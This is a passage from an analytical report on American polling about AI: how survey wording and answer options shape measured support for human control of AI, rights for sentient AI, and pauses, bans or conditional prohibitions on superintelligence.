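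Support was lower when the institute asked who should control AI. Voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Part of the drop from 86% is probably due to the format, since these voters had to choose between two approaches. But FLI's phrase "humans in charge" also doesn't specify which humans, so a voter who trusts Congress and one who trusts engineers can both support it and still disagree about who should control AI.

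Most voters in the same survey seem to want control to be a condition for building AI rather than a reason to stop. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, with 14% unsure. Under the standards option, companies would have to prevent people from using their most advanced models to make biological weapons, and prevent the models from evading human control. When the alternative was a ban on systems more powerful than today's, respondents still preferred standards, by 66% to 21%. At least 48% of respondents must have both preferred standards to that ban and agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. These views are compatible if people expect safe systems that are more powerful than today's but not yet smarter than humans.

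AP-NORC's September poll is a useful check on these figures because it used a probability-based sample and neither sponsor campaigns on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the poll said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The campaign groups found similar results, so their large majorities for control probably don't come only from sympathetic volunteers or leading questions.

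AP-NORC's respondents distinguished between goals. About half gave the same rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, but protecting workers did about as well as human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. Someone like him could rate human control as extremely important because of either danger or both. Only the robots have much to do with succession, and a successionist would say that they misrepresent it.

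### Decisions about people

Questions about everyday decisions are easier to interpret because respondents can imagine applying for a job or loan themselves. In July 2026 a team led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults recruited without random selection. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives results for five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, which students a college admits, which prisoners get parole and which patients have a medical procedure first. For each one, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide alone with nobody supervising it. The share who wanted AI to have no part at all ranged from 45% to 54%. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist a human who makes the final decision, compared with 26% for parole.

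Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain these answers, since 72% of the sample had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used one every day. Distrust explains only part of them, because 46% expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. So for each of the five decisions, more than a third of adults must have had that confidence and still refused to let AI decide alone. They may want somebody an applicant can appeal to, or somebody to blame when a decision is wrong. Confidence that a system serves the public interest and is usually right would not meet either need.

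The Rutgers results are harder to reconcile with the Haskins survey of likely voters aged 18 to 39, in which 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. One would expect people who trust AI with a country's laws to trust it with a car loan too. But the Haskins respondents were younger and were asked about an advanced system, whereas the Rutgers respondents were probably thinking of the AI they already use. People may also find it easier to hand over power in the abstract than to picture a machine rejecting their own application. If so, questions about the future of civilisation, which are very abstract, could overstate how willing people would be to hand over power in practice.

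Most questions about human control don't test whether people would still want it if AI made fewer mistakes than humans do. The Quinnipiac University Poll came closer in March 2026, when it telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults and asked them to suppose it were proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. In that case, 81% would still prefer to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% would rely solely on the human, and 3% solely on the AI.

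Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac interprets the result as a lack of trust in AI, but many respondents may have wanted both readers for a practical reason. A tool can be more accurate than a doctor and still miss something the doctor would notice, so using both could catch more errors. The 14% who chose the less accurate human reader alone are stronger evidence of a preference for humans as such. The 95% who wanted a human involved overlap heavily with the 84% who wanted AI involved, so either figure could be reported as the main finding.

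Respondents to the scan question were not told who prevails when the doctor and the tool disagree. Control matters at that point, and someone who answered "both" might follow whichever was more often right. Reading a scan also differs from granting parole because the patient either has a tumour or does not, so one reader can be shown to be more accurate than another. A parole board has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a prisoner deserves another chance, and people who disagree about those things won't agree on which decisions are accurate. This may help explain why about half of the Rutgers sample wanted no AI in such decisions.

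Quinnipiac also found that 80% of respondents would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, while 15% would be willing. Respondents were more divided about the military using AI to select targets, which 51% opposed and 36% supported. The stakes are much higher there than in an office, so people evidently don't object in proportion to the harm AI could do. One difference is that the AI supervisor would give orders to the respondents themselves. Another is that Quinnipiac didn't specify whether an officer would have to approve each target, and supporters may have assumed so.

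### The moral rank of humans

The AIMS survey addressed moral rank more directly than any of these polls, and 80% of respondents agreed that AI systems should be subservient to humans. But many of the answers about sentient AI don't suggest that people see AI as mere property. In the 2023 results, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and 38% supported legal rights for it, while 69% supported banning its development (a second AIMS figure for the ban is 70%).

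Support falls as the commitment grows. In one wave, 59% agreed with developing welfare standards to protect sentient AI, 37% agreed with giving it legal rights, and 30% considered its welfare one of the most important social issues in the world. Respect is the vaguest of these commitments and probably the least demanding. People can treat a dog with respect without thinking it should be able to own property or sue, and respondents may have meant something similar for AI.

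*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), which reports a supplementary AIMS survey of 1,099 adults, calculates agreement only among respondents who had an opinion and counts "somewhat agree" as agreement. If a fifth of a sample had no opinion, a reported 70% would be 56% of the whole sample. Many people may have no opinion on a subject as unfamiliar as the rights of sentient machines.

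The choice of panel also affects the results. The Sentience Institute compared a sample recruited through Ipsos with users of Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The Prolific users had less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic traits, so weighting by age or education would not have removed it. The 2023 figures may also be out of date, since the institute ran another wave in 2025.

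People can consistently respect sentient AI, support its rights and want to ban it, because they can oppose creating such beings and still want to treat them decently once they exist. A person might support the ban because they think sentient AI would have rights and expect companies to copy, sell and delete such beings for profit. People who oppose breeding animals for laboratories often reason the same way, and they still think the animals already there deserve decent treatment. Someone else might support the ban out of fear of AI and still think it wrong to be cruel to a machine that can suffer.

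Many people must hold at least two of these views. If every respondent had an opinion on both respect and the ban, at least 40% agreed with both. If 15% had no opinion on each question, the minimum would be about 19%. The totals can't show how many of these people also support legal rights. With agreement at 71%, 69% and 38%, it is possible that nobody agreed with all three.

Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI, or were more cautious about developing it, were on average less concerned about how humans treat it. The same pattern appeared in the main 2023 survey, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, suggest that more attention to the dangers of AI could reduce people's moral concern for it. The evidence for that is thin, because a correlation can't show that one attitude causes the other, and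 because the fall in support for treating sentient AI with respect between 2021 and 2023 was too small to distinguish from chance, even though perceived threat rose significantly.

The belief that AI should be subservient was not clearly related to fear of AI or concern for it. Pauketat and colleagues think it may reflect a separate belief in a moral hierarchy with humans above AI. If they are right, people might not accept AI as an equal even if it were made safer or they were convinced that it can suffer. Religion may be one source of such a belief. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that more religious AI researchers were slightly less likely to think that AI systems with subjective experience should be respected and treated the same as other people.

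What an AI is made of or descended from could also matter. AIMS respondents felt more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for AI characters in video games. The Sentience Institute also measures "substratism", which it defines as prejudice against beings made of materials that are not carbon-based. Calling this prejudice assumes that the material shouldn't matter, which many people who put humans first would dispute. Others may not care about the material but feel more loyalty to their own species, as parents do to their own children.

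Jacy Reese Anthis's colleagues at the Sentience Institute describe the public as "not indifferent" to a future that includes AI interests alongside human ones. People can accept that kind of coexistence without accepting AI as humanity's successor. The AIMS questions also did not require respondents to give anything up. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cautions that people who support AI welfare in principle may not be willing to make real trade-offs for it. Asking whether to cut a town's electricity or shut down a sentient AI would reveal more about how people rank human and AI interests than asking about respect for AI.

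## Questions about banning or delaying superintelligence

People who want humans to keep control of AI don't necessarily want a law against building superintelligence. Since 2023 pollsters have asked Americans about stopping or delaying it in more than a dozen ways, and the share in favour has ranged from 21% to 82%. Much of that range probably comes from differences in the rule proposed and the alternative offered. For example, a permanent ban, unlike a conditional one, would still apply after somebody had proved superintelligence safe.

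The table sorts the main questions by what respondents supported. Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm. The AIMS percentages exclude respondents with no opinion. Asterisks mark shares calculated by subtraction, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Type of measure | Wording, quoted or closely paraphrased | Poll | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Superhuman AI should never be developed | Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025 | 30% | — | — |
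| Ban with no stated end | Ban artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | AIMS, 2023 | 63% | — | left out |
| Ban with no stated end | Global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | AIMS, 2023 | 64% | — | left out |
| Permanent ban plus pause | Temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% | 25% | 7%* |
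| Conditional prohibition | Develop superhuman AI only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025 | 34%* | — | — |
| Conditional prohibition | Prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, with strong public support | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 69% | 9% | 22%* |
| Conditional prohibition | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
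| Conditional prohibition | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Conditional prohibition | Ban on systems more powerful than today's, rather than mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Pause | Six-month pause on AI development | AIMS, 2023 | 69% | — | left out |
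| Pause | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025 | 64% | — | — |
| Pause | Pause more advanced models, rather than continue | Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 48% | 31% | 21%* |
| Aim of regulation | Regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence | AI Policy Institute with YouGov, September 2023 | 63% | 16% | 21% |
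| No rule named | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 58% | — | — |

### Permanent bans

FLI's 2025 survey gives the clearest measure of support for a permanent ban, because respondents could choose between never developing superhuman AI and waiting until it was safe. According to Bryson Gillette, 30% of adults said that nobody should ever develop it. Such a ban would rule out AI succession along with every other use of superintelligence.

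In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% favoured banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, more than twice FLI's 30%. The different answer options may explain some of the gap. AIMS respondents could support or oppose a ban but couldn't choose to wait for proof of safety, so people who preferred to wait probably supported the ban. Adding the 34% of FLI respondents who wanted proof first to the 30% gives 64%, almost the same as the AIMS figure. The match may be partly coincidence, since the surveys were two years apart and the AIMS figure would be lower if it counted people without an opinion.

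AIMS also did not define artificial general intelligence. In 2023, 34% of its respondents thought that it already existed, and 24% thought that artificial superintelligence did. Some supporters of the ban may therefore have had ChatGPT in mind and been expressing a dislike of current products.

Training a large AI system takes a lot of computing power, so a government could enforce a ban by forbidding the data centres that supply it. The AIMS survey included one item on enforcement, and 64% of respondents supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. This was one point higher than support for the ban itself, even though the data-centre ban turns a general aim into a restriction on buildings and investment. People who take the danger seriously may also accept the restrictions needed to enforce a ban, or respondents may have answered both questions from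 a general feeling about AI without thinking much about either policy.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The act would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, and direct the United States to pursue international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

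Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the following week. But the question covered both the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so voters who wanted only the pause had to support both or reject both. The poll therefore doesn't measure how many voters want a permanent ban, and FLI's earlier 30% suggests that many of the bill's supporters might have preferred something less final, given the choice.

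The bill also defines its target more narrowly than most polls define superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, it covers programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down. If respondents heard that definition, some may have supported the bill because they objected to machines that nobody can switch off, and might not object to equally intelligent machines that people could switch off.

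Opposition to the bill was much higher than the 9% who disagreed with FLI's conditional prohibition in February. Respondents may find more to object to in a bill than in a principle, especially when the bill also halts work on less powerful systems. In the Data for Progress poll, 7% of respondents had no opinion, compared with 22% in FLI's. If Data for Progress made it harder to answer "don't know", some otherwise undecided people probably chose each side.

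Most supporters of these bans probably don't think that creating AI is wrong in itself. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The questions were about AI in general, and respondents might have been less tolerant of superintelligence. Still, the results suggest that a campaign for a permanent ban would have to persuade many people who are willing to weigh the benefits.

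### What FLI's 64% contains

The most quoted result of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2025 survey is that 64% of adults think superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That total includes the 30% who said "never", which leaves 34% who said not until it is proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette also asked about "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and FLI gives the split between the two answers for that technology.

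| View of how the technology should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34%* |
| Total "not bought in" | 57% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in" | 17% | 16% |
| Remainder | 4%* | 4%* |

"Bought in" is Bryson Gillette's term for people who would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. So FLI is right that most adults don't want companies to build superhuman AI under current conditions. But the same answers show that at least half would accept it under some conditions, counting the 34% who want proof first and the 16% who are bought in.

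The 34% may disagree about how long a prohibition should last. Someone who believes that nobody could ever prove superhuman AI safe wants a permanent ban in practice, while someone who expects a convincing proof in three years wants a short delay. They may also disagree about who would have to be convinced. Some might accept a company's own tests, while others might insist on international inspectors.

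People who insist on human control before anyone builds superhuman AI also appear to reject an AI successor, since a system that humans can control has not taken their place. But this condition applies before the system exists, so it doesn't show whether those respondents would object if later generations, having lived safely with such systems, chose to hand over power.

The biggest difference between the two technologies is in the share who said "never", which is 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. The share who wanted proof first is six points lower, so total opposition, at 64%, is only seven points higher. At least 13% of adults must have ruled out superhuman AI permanently without ruling out expert-level AI. Greater capability seems to have made opposition more absolute as well as more common.

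Many Americans, though, also object to AI well short of superintelligence, at the level of machines that could do the work of a good doctor or lawyer. Bryson Gillette reports that 18% of the people who were not bought in to superhuman AI, or about 12% of all adults, were ambiguous about or bought in to this expert-level AI. The other objectors, about 52% of adults, either objected to expert-level AI too or were unsure about it.

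The numbers also imply that about 4% of adults objected to expert-level AI but not to superhuman AI. This is odd, because anyone worried by a machine as capable as an expert should be at least as worried by a more capable one. Some of these respondents were probably unsure about superhuman AI, and others may have answered carelessly. Bryson Gillette's summary puts the share of adults who were bought in to expert-level AI at "just under 1-in-10", but the detailed results give 17%.

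In a separate set of questions in the same survey, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. This figure is easy to confuse with the first 64%, but the pause would cover expert-level systems as well as superhuman ones, and it would stop work already under way. A person could want proof of safety before anyone completes a superhuman system but oppose an immediate pause, perhaps because they think researchers need better systems to learn how to control them. Based on the totals alone, the overlap between the two groups could be anywhere from 28% to 64% of adults.

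Respondents rated the pause alongside other approaches and could support more than one. The pause had 64% support, and slow, heavily regulated development had 73%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, even though a pause would stop development and regulation would let it continue. These people may have been happy with either. The 64% is good evidence that most adults find a pause acceptable, but it doesn't show that they would choose a pause over strict regulation.

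### Conditional prohibitions

In FLI's February 2026 poll, 69% of likely voters agreed with a conditional prohibition on superintelligence when asked about it on its own. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until there was strong public support. This second requirement, which FLI leaves out of its list of highlights, is unusual among the polls because it would keep superintelligence illegal without strong public support, even if scientists were satisfied.

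People who want a permanent ban had no good answer to this question. They could agree, because a prohibition that might end is better than none, or disagree because it might end. Only 9% disagreed, so if 30% still wanted a permanent ban, as in the previous autumn, most of them must have agreed or been undecided. They could account for as many as 30 points of the 69% who agreed, though the totals don't set a minimum. This poll sampled likely voters, unlike the earlier one, so the comparison is approximate.

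In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found more support, 82%, for the condition that companies should demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans. The two polls were four months apart, but the weaker requirement is a more likely explanation for the 13-point difference than a change of opinion. A company might meet this condition with a convincing demonstration, without waiting for scientific consensus or public support. The statement was also about what companies should do and did not mention a legal prohibition, so an opponent of government regulation could agree with it.

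The institute also asked the same voters to choose between policies, one of which was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Given a choice between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban over mandatory safety standards. The institute interprets this as voters rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for a prohibition.

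That seems right, and it weakens the case for treating FLI's 69% as a demand for a ban. FLI did not offer standards as an alternative, so some who agreed may have wanted serious restrictions of any kind. But the 21% isn't a fair estimate of support for banning superintelligence either. The institute's ban would have stopped the next generation of ordinary AI models, including those that might help doctors or programmers without coming close to superintelligence. Voters could reject a ban that broad and still want one that applied only to machines far more capable than people.

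### Pauses

A pause is in principle the mildest of these measures, but polls have not consistently found more support for it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development and 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Supporting one doesn't imply supporting the other, since someone who wants a ban could oppose the pause as too short to matter, and someone who wants a pause might only want to give regulators time to catch up. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of pausing AI research in 2023, with 19% to 23% opposed. A survey that used more neutral wording and polled 2,444 adults found 51% in favour, 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

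The most recent result is lower. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48% of Americans in Politico's September 2026 poll favoured pausing the development of more advanced models, while 31% favoured continuing. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) dates the interviews to 13–15 September. Support for a pause fell short of a majority even though the Anthropic employees' warnings were in the news at the time.

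The wording of the options may be part of the explanation. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, supporters of the pause agreed that AI is already good enough, so developers should stop to reduce the risks. The other option was to continue to gain significant benefits. Someone waiting for AI to help cure a relative's illness doesn't think today's AI is good enough, even if they also worry about the risks. FLI's question didn't present such benefits as the alternative to a pause, although respondents had rated several benefits of advanced AI earlier in the survey.

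A poll from the same week suggests that many people want something short of a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. Someone with those views could reasonably oppose a pause, support a ban on superintelligence alone, and call for slower development in the meantime.

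### Preventing superintelligence without a specific rule

The AI Policy Institute's September 2023 poll with YouGov was an early attempt to measure opposition to superintelligence itself. Vox, which received the results first, reported that 63% of voters thought regulation should aim to actively prevent it. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* adds that 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. According to the article, the question described the goal of regulation as delaying superintelligence, but the headline says respondents want to prevent it from "ever being achieved".

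A voter who wants superintelligence to arrive only after governments have prepared for it would support delaying it but oppose preventing it forever. The question also did not specify what regulators would do. They might limit computing power, require licences or forbid certain research, and a voter could support the aim while opposing all of these measures. The 63% is therefore better evidence that voters want to hold superintelligence back than that they support a ban.

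Other questions in the poll suggest that voters were serious about this wish. Vox reports that 67% of voters wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. The institute presented the argument about China in five ways, and most respondents rejected it each time. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that voters preferred to focus on powerful unknown threats over weaker known ones by 46% to 22%. Roughly a third preferred neither or did not know.

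Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The survey's main question did not mention regulation. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It also found that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

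People may oppose a company's plans without wanting to outlaw them, just as they may oppose a new casino in their town and still think the owner has a right to build it. Some respondents may also have objected to companies building superintelligence but might have accepted it from a public laboratory. In either case, the 58% would overestimate support for a ban. It would underestimate support if some voters were undecided about the companies but would have accepted a ban as a precaution.

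At least 19% of these voters both opposed building superintelligence and expected humans to have little or no control over it. The overlap is probably much larger, because losing control is an obvious reason to object. But it is consistent with the totals that up to 42% of voters expected little or no control without saying they opposed building it. Some of them may have been undecided, others may have thought the benefits worth the risk, and a few may have found losing control acceptable.

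### Whether support has risen since 2023

The polls don't establish that support for banning or delaying superintelligence has risen since 2023. In September 2023, 63% wanted regulation to prevent it, and in February 2026, 69% supported a conditional prohibition, but those two polls measured support for different things. None of the table's ban, prohibition or pause questions was repeated with the same wording in a different year.

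The apparent trend depends on which polls are compared. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 80% supported prevention in the 2023 poll. Support for FLI's conditional prohibition in 2026 was eight points higher, at 88%, while support for the Sanders–Casar bill was seven points lower, at 73%. The second comparison is not good evidence of a decline either, because agreeing that regulation should have a certain aim is much easier than supporting a bill that would stop work on advanced AI.

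Support for a pause seems to have fallen. Estimates in 2023 ranged from 51% to 69%, and Politico's September 2026 poll found 48%. The most neutral of the 2023 surveys is probably the fairest comparison. Among people who took a side, support works out to 67% in that survey and 61% in Politico's poll. The difference could be because Politico's other option promised significant benefits, or because the earlier survey let people remain neutral.

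The baseline level of support for slowing AI is also uncertain. Earlier US polls listed by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, vary widely. In one by Public First, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. In an Ipsos poll, 75% considered unchecked development a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down. With a baseline anywhere between a third and three-quarters, a real rise of five or ten points would be hard to detect.

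Questions about the pace of AI provide a slightly better comparison. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, the shares were 64%, 27% and 8%, according to the Los Angeles Times. Among people who chose one of these three answers, "too fast" rose from 60% to 65% and "too slow" from 3% to 8%. The rise in "too fast" is 15 points when all respondents are counted, because 19% of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers.

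A five-point increase is about as large as the margin of error on the difference between two polls of this size, and AIMS drew its sample from opt-in panels while AP-NORC used a probability-based sample. Worry about the pace of AI may well have grown, particularly among people who had no opinion in 2023, but that would not show that more people want a ban. In September 2026, most of CBS's respondents thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Three years earlier, most voters had rejected that argument in all five versions the AI Policy Institute polled. The wording differed here too, but the contrast makes it harder to assume that growing worry about AI has increased support for stopping it.

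## How wording and answer options change the result

The lowest and highest levels of support for stopping or delaying superintelligence, 21% and 82%, both came from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 voters. The same people were surveyed, so the gap presumably comes mainly from what the institute asked. Other pollsters have also asked nearly the same question in different ways, and comparing their results gives a rough idea of how many points wording or answer options can add or remove.

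### Agreeing with opposite statements

Researchers can detect acquiescence by including both a statement and its opposite. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed with the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support", for a total of 108%.

Pauketat and colleagues list both statements in one questionnaire and don't mention splitting the sample, so all 1,099 respondents apparently rated both. According to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), respondents could answer on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral midpoint, or choose "no opinion". The percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion".

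If everyone with an opinion had been consistent, the two figures would add up to 100%. The extra eight points equal the share who agreed with both statements minus the share who disagreed with both, so at least 8% agreed with both. Random clicking can't explain this, because people who click at random agree with each statement about half the time, so their two figures also add up to about 100%.

But acquiescence doesn't account for the majority in favour of regulation. If exactly 8% agreed with both statements and nobody disagreed with both, then 63% consistently favoured regulation and 29% consistently opposed it, which puts support at 68% among people with a consistent view. If 20% agreed with both and 12% disagreed with both, the split would be 51% to 17%, and support would be 75%. The 37% figure therefore overstates opposition, while the 71% figure is probably close to what a better question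 would have found.

These calculations assume that the same people had no opinion on both statements. If a tenth of the sample had no opinion on the first and a different tenth had none on the second, the totals would be possible without anyone agreeing with both. Pauketat and colleagues have published the raw data, so a researcher could count how many people agreed with both. Some of them may have had a good reason, since a person can support a safety test that delays a dangerous model and oppose paperwork that delays every model.

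The AIMS statements about bans also begin with "I support", so acquiescence would inflate support for all of them. Excluding 8% of respondents as automatic agreers lowers support for banning smarter-than-human AI from 63% to 60% (55 of 92). A forced choice avoids this problem because respondents can't agree with both sides. It works well only if the two sides differ on a single point, and the statements in FLI's 2026 poll bundled several together.

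### Slowing AI as an alternative to stopping it

In September 2026, respondents to the CBS News poll generally wanted to slow AI development down, and "very few" wanted to stop it completely. The text of CBS's article gives no percentages for either answer. In an earlier CBS News (2026) poll, conducted in May, 18% expected AI to increase the number of jobs, 65% expected a decrease and 17% expected no effect. Those shares add up to 100%, so CBS either offered no "not sure" option or left those answers out. The full September results are worth checking for a "not sure" option. If there was none, undecided respondents had to pick something, and slowing down is the natural choice for someone torn between stopping and carrying on.

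The CBS result is compatible with majority support for banning superintelligence. Stopping AI completely would mean giving up tools people already use and the medical breakthroughs most CBS respondents expected, whereas banning superintelligence wouldn't take away anything they have now.

The answer options affect the result, as does the technology asked about. Most polls that found a majority for a ban did not offer slower development or strict regulation as an alternative, so people who wanted only that had to support the ban or appear unconcerned. CBS let them choose slowing down. But it did not ask separately about superintelligence, so we can't tell how many of the people who chose that option would also support a ban on superintelligence.

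A middle option can also draw people away from the answer that favours speed. Two polls in 2025 offered only two choices. In the Fox News poll, about 80% of voters favoured a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid advancement (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In the Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% wanted rapid progress despite the errors (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). When AP-NORC included "about right" among the answers in September 2026, 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times).

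The middle answer may have taken about 15 points from the cautious side and more than half of the support for speed. However, AP-NORC asked about the present pace, while the other two asked how people should develop AI. Someone can want careful development and also think companies are already careful enough.

The wording of the options matters even when a question has only two sides. AI Impacts lists at least three wordings that the AI Policy Institute and YouGov used in 2023 to ask about slowing AI.

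| What respondents could support | For slowing | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Going "slowly and deliberately", rather than speeding up (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% |
| Slowing development and deployment, rather than developing and deploying AI more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| The view that stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be a good thing | 62% | 26% |

Support was 20 points higher for going "slowly and deliberately" than for stopping or significantly slowing progress. "Deliberately" suggests good judgment, which hardly anyone opposes, while "stopped" suggests losing something. The third question asked for agreement with one statement, so acquiescence (the tendency to agree with whatever is stated) should have raised its result. It still had the least support, apparently because its strong proposal put off more people than acquiescence added.

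### What respondents read first

Before rating the benefits and risks of superhuman AI, respondents in FLI's 2025 survey read six examples of what it could do. Most were achievements, such as scientific discoveries beyond human reach, solutions to old mathematical problems and better coordination of global shipping. A more threatening example was strategic planning, including for a military campaign, that could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". Bryson Gillette did not tell respondents whether people could control such a system.

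The firm used stronger language for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. For expert-level AI, respondents read that proponents expected "many benefits" and critics warned of "significant risks". For superhuman AI, these became "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The share who said nobody should ever develop the technology was 17% for expert-level AI and 30% for superhuman AI, and some of the difference could come from the adjectives rather than the capability. Using the same adjectives in both descriptions would have ruled this out.

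Respondents read that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within weeks, but not that some researchers disagree. This might have frightened people into opposing superhuman AI, but Bryson Gillette reports that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to it, so most evidently did not just adopt what they had read. No comparison group answered without the description, so its effect on the other answers is unknown.

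Two days after FLI's interviews ended, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began surveying 2,519 adults with a very different introduction. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, gave self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces, and film and music recommendations as examples of AI. They also wrote that some AI technologies "can replace humans for many tasks", which in that context probably brought jobs to mind. Of their respondents, 61% supported research involving AI, while 64% of FLI's supported an immediate pause on advanced AI. Either figure could appear in a headline about what Americans think of AI development, but the two groups had read about different technologies.

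A survey can instead present the case for each side before asking people to decide. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland used this method with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal, judged arguments for and against it, and then said whether they favoured it. Experts from each side had checked that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available.

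The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results for AI that makes important decisions about people, such as in hiring or healthcare. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulating it convincing, and between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. At least 36% must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end, 79% favoured making companies pass a government test before putting such programs into use, compared with 81% in a similar survey in 2024.

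This is good evidence that people still support regulating AI after seeing the counterarguments. It is weaker evidence about views on superintelligence, which the Maryland survey didn't cover. The respondents also came from opt-in panels. The published results include only final opinions, so they don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Pollsters could find out by asking the same question before and after presenting the arguments.

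### Repeating a question about a pause

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for developers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. YouGov asked Americans in three ways whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and other researchers asked modified versions of the question.

The research group Rethink Priorities ran one of the repeats. Its poll mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, to reduce the pressure to agree with them, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities (2023) reports 51% support. AIMS asked about the pause twice, once with the letter's argument and once with its critics' argument. The two AIMS figures here are shares of all respondents, including those with no opinion.

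| Survey, 2023 | What respondents read about the letter | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Three versions, one with a short statement of opposition | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Some technology leaders signed it and others disagreed | 51% | 25% |
| AIMS, May–July | More than 1,000 leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity" | 69% | — |
| AIMS, May–July | Critics said AI research could bring enormous benefits | 66% | — |

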